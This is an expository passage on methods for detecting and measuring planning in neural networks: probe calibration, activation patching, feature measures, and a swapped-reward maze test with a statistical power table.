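Researchers can measure how often an instrument detects plans by training some networks that must hold a ten-step plan and others that need none, then having someone test them without knowing which is which. If the instrument finds the plan in all 30 networks that have one, its true rate of missing such plans could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

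Researchers have already built suitable networks, including the small recurrent networks that had to remember nine symbols and the networks trained on Wu and colleagues' sine task, in which linear probes found the prepared values. The networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) are particularly useful because the researchers controlled how many steps of search each problem needed. These six-layer transformers had to find the next step towards a goal in graphs of up to 41 points. With the right training, they solved nearly all problems that needed up to 20 steps.

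The researchers then disturbed one attention connection at a time and traced which parts of the input the important connections depended on. This showed that the network was merging lists of reachable points. A probe for the fifth step of the route might well find nothing, since the network has to output only the next step, but a probe for whether one point can reach another should succeed. Running both would show how much a step-by-step probe understates a search of known depth.

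In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk at the research organisation FAR AI, Garriga-Alonso proposed a similar programme. He would build toy networks with known rewards inside them, test whether probes can find the rewards, and then move on to realistic networks such as Sokoban agents. He had found it very easy to see how his first toy networks planned, and concluded that they were unrealistic. The main weakness of calibration is that toy networks may be unrealistic in this way, so a method that finds every planted plan may still miss one that arose naturally in another format.

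A more natural way to plant a plan is to teach a model to reason in writing and then gradually remove the written steps, so that it has to do the same reasoning internally. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis used this method to get their small transformer to plan six steps ahead on graphs with two chains, twice as far as it had learned to plan unaided. The method didn't fully work on more complicated graphs. A company could try it on a copy of a frontier model, though this would require further training.

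### Stronger probes, joint patches and unguessed goals

Testing the same probes on an untrained network can help show how much of the gain from a more powerful probe comes from the probe's own computation. Suppose accuracy on the fifth upcoming move rises from 40 to 70 per cent when the probe can multiply activations. If accuracy also rises by 30 points on an untrained network, the probe is probably computing the move. If it stays flat there, the trained network has done at least part of the computation. Lee and Kondor tested increasingly powerful probes on small problems, but it seems that no one has yet run a full series with these controls for plans.

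To keep the probe from computing the answer itself, Wu and colleagues chose a target that a linear probe couldn't compute from the input. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is less than 10⁻²⁰ for their random numbers, so a linear probe that finds the sine must be reading something the network computed. A planning study could choose its targets in the same way, though stronger probes would require harder targets.

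For plans that are spread out or duplicated, it is more efficient to replace every layer's activations at a position first. If that changes the output, researchers can use smaller patches to find the parts responsible. Ma and Rui did roughly this, narrowing from whole hidden states to five heads. They also inserted activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, which almost never produced the new rhyme, so the effect didn't come from disruption alone.

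Their patching needed only 100 completions for each layer and position, whereas steering needed 10 to 100 times as much data. With 100 completions for each combination, testing 100 layers at ten positions would take 100,000 short completions. A frontier company could easily run that many, but outsiders would need access to the model's activations.

Probes for goals, such as a rhyme or a paragraph's topic, have found information that exact-word probes would miss, but somebody has to guess the goal first. Rofin and colleagues' measure Q can avoid this guess because it finds features with delayed effects before anyone has interpreted them. However, Q requires a dictionary of features for the model. Training transcoders is one way to get such a dictionary, and Ma and Rui describe it as effectively a second training run.

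### A consequence twenty steps away

All of these methods look for something inside the network. The last design tests only whether a distant consequence changes what the network does now, so it works whether the network stores a list of steps, a goal or a value estimate.

Suppose a left and a right corridor lead away from a junction in a maze, each d steps long. One ends in a reward of 1 and the other in nothing. The researcher makes a second version of the maze with the ends swapped. Everything less than d steps away is identical, so if the agent's first move changes, it must depend on something d steps ahead.

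Take an agent that sees the whole maze, estimates values accurately and discounts rewards by 0.8 per step after the first. A reward d steps away is then worth 0.8^(d−1). The agent's choices are slightly random, and it goes left with probability

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_left − V_right)/0.1))

where V_left and V_right are the values of the two directions. The table shows how this probability changes when the ends are swapped, and how many runs of each version a researcher needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

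| Distance d | P(left), reward on left | P(left), reward on right | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.4% | 0.6% | Fewer than 10 |
| 8 | 89.1% | 10.9% | Fewer than 10 |
| 12 | 70.2% | 29.8% | 20 |
| 16 | 58.7% | 41.3% | 125 |
| 20 | 53.6% | 46.4% | 750 |

With 50 runs of each version, the researcher would have only about an 11 per cent chance of noticing the effect at 20 steps, and would probably report a shorter horizon. With 2,000 runs, the chance would be above 99 per cent, so finding nothing would be strong evidence that no effect of that size exists. If the reward were 5 instead of 1, about 30 runs would be enough at 20 steps.

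A researcher who can read the network's probabilities directly doesn't need repeated runs. But any change to the input may shift the probabilities slightly, even in a network with no foresight, so the researcher needs to use many mazes and check that the shift is consistently towards the reward. Changing something irrelevant at the same distance, such as the colour of the floor, should produce no consistent shift.

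A positive result shows that the outcome horizon is at least d steps, but not how the network reaches that horizon. Revaluation tests can help distinguish stored values from search. New mazes also help, because a network can't have stored the values of squares it has never seen and must compute something from the picture.

Star graphs are close to this design, because only the name of a distant point determines the right answer. The names are new each time, so stored values don't help. All-or-nothing scoring can still hide partial success. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis gave their fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5-7B chains longer than those it had trained on, in 95 per cent of its errors it named a point on the correct chain, but not the one next to the centre. The model had apparently traced the chain back from its far end and stopped too soon.

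The test seems largely untried on language models in more realistic situations. It would take little compute, since 750 runs of two versions at 20 distances comes to 30,000 short prompts. It is much harder to keep everything that comes before the outcome the same in both versions. If only one prompt mentions that the model will lose access to a tool in thirty steps, the model may react to the words rather than the consequence. It is better to describe both outcomes in both prompts and swap which choice leads to which. The two prompts then contain the same words, and the researcher can repeat the swap with the outcomes three, ten and thirty steps away.

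Changing the prompt can only show whether a model's choices depend on consequences that the prompt describes. But a model might have learned to favour certain actions because of what followed them in training, and keep favouring them whatever the prompt says. To test for that, researchers would have to train two copies of the model, changing only a distant reward between them, and compare the copies' early choices. This is easy with a maze agent, but with a frontier model it would mean repeating at least the part of training that uses rewards.
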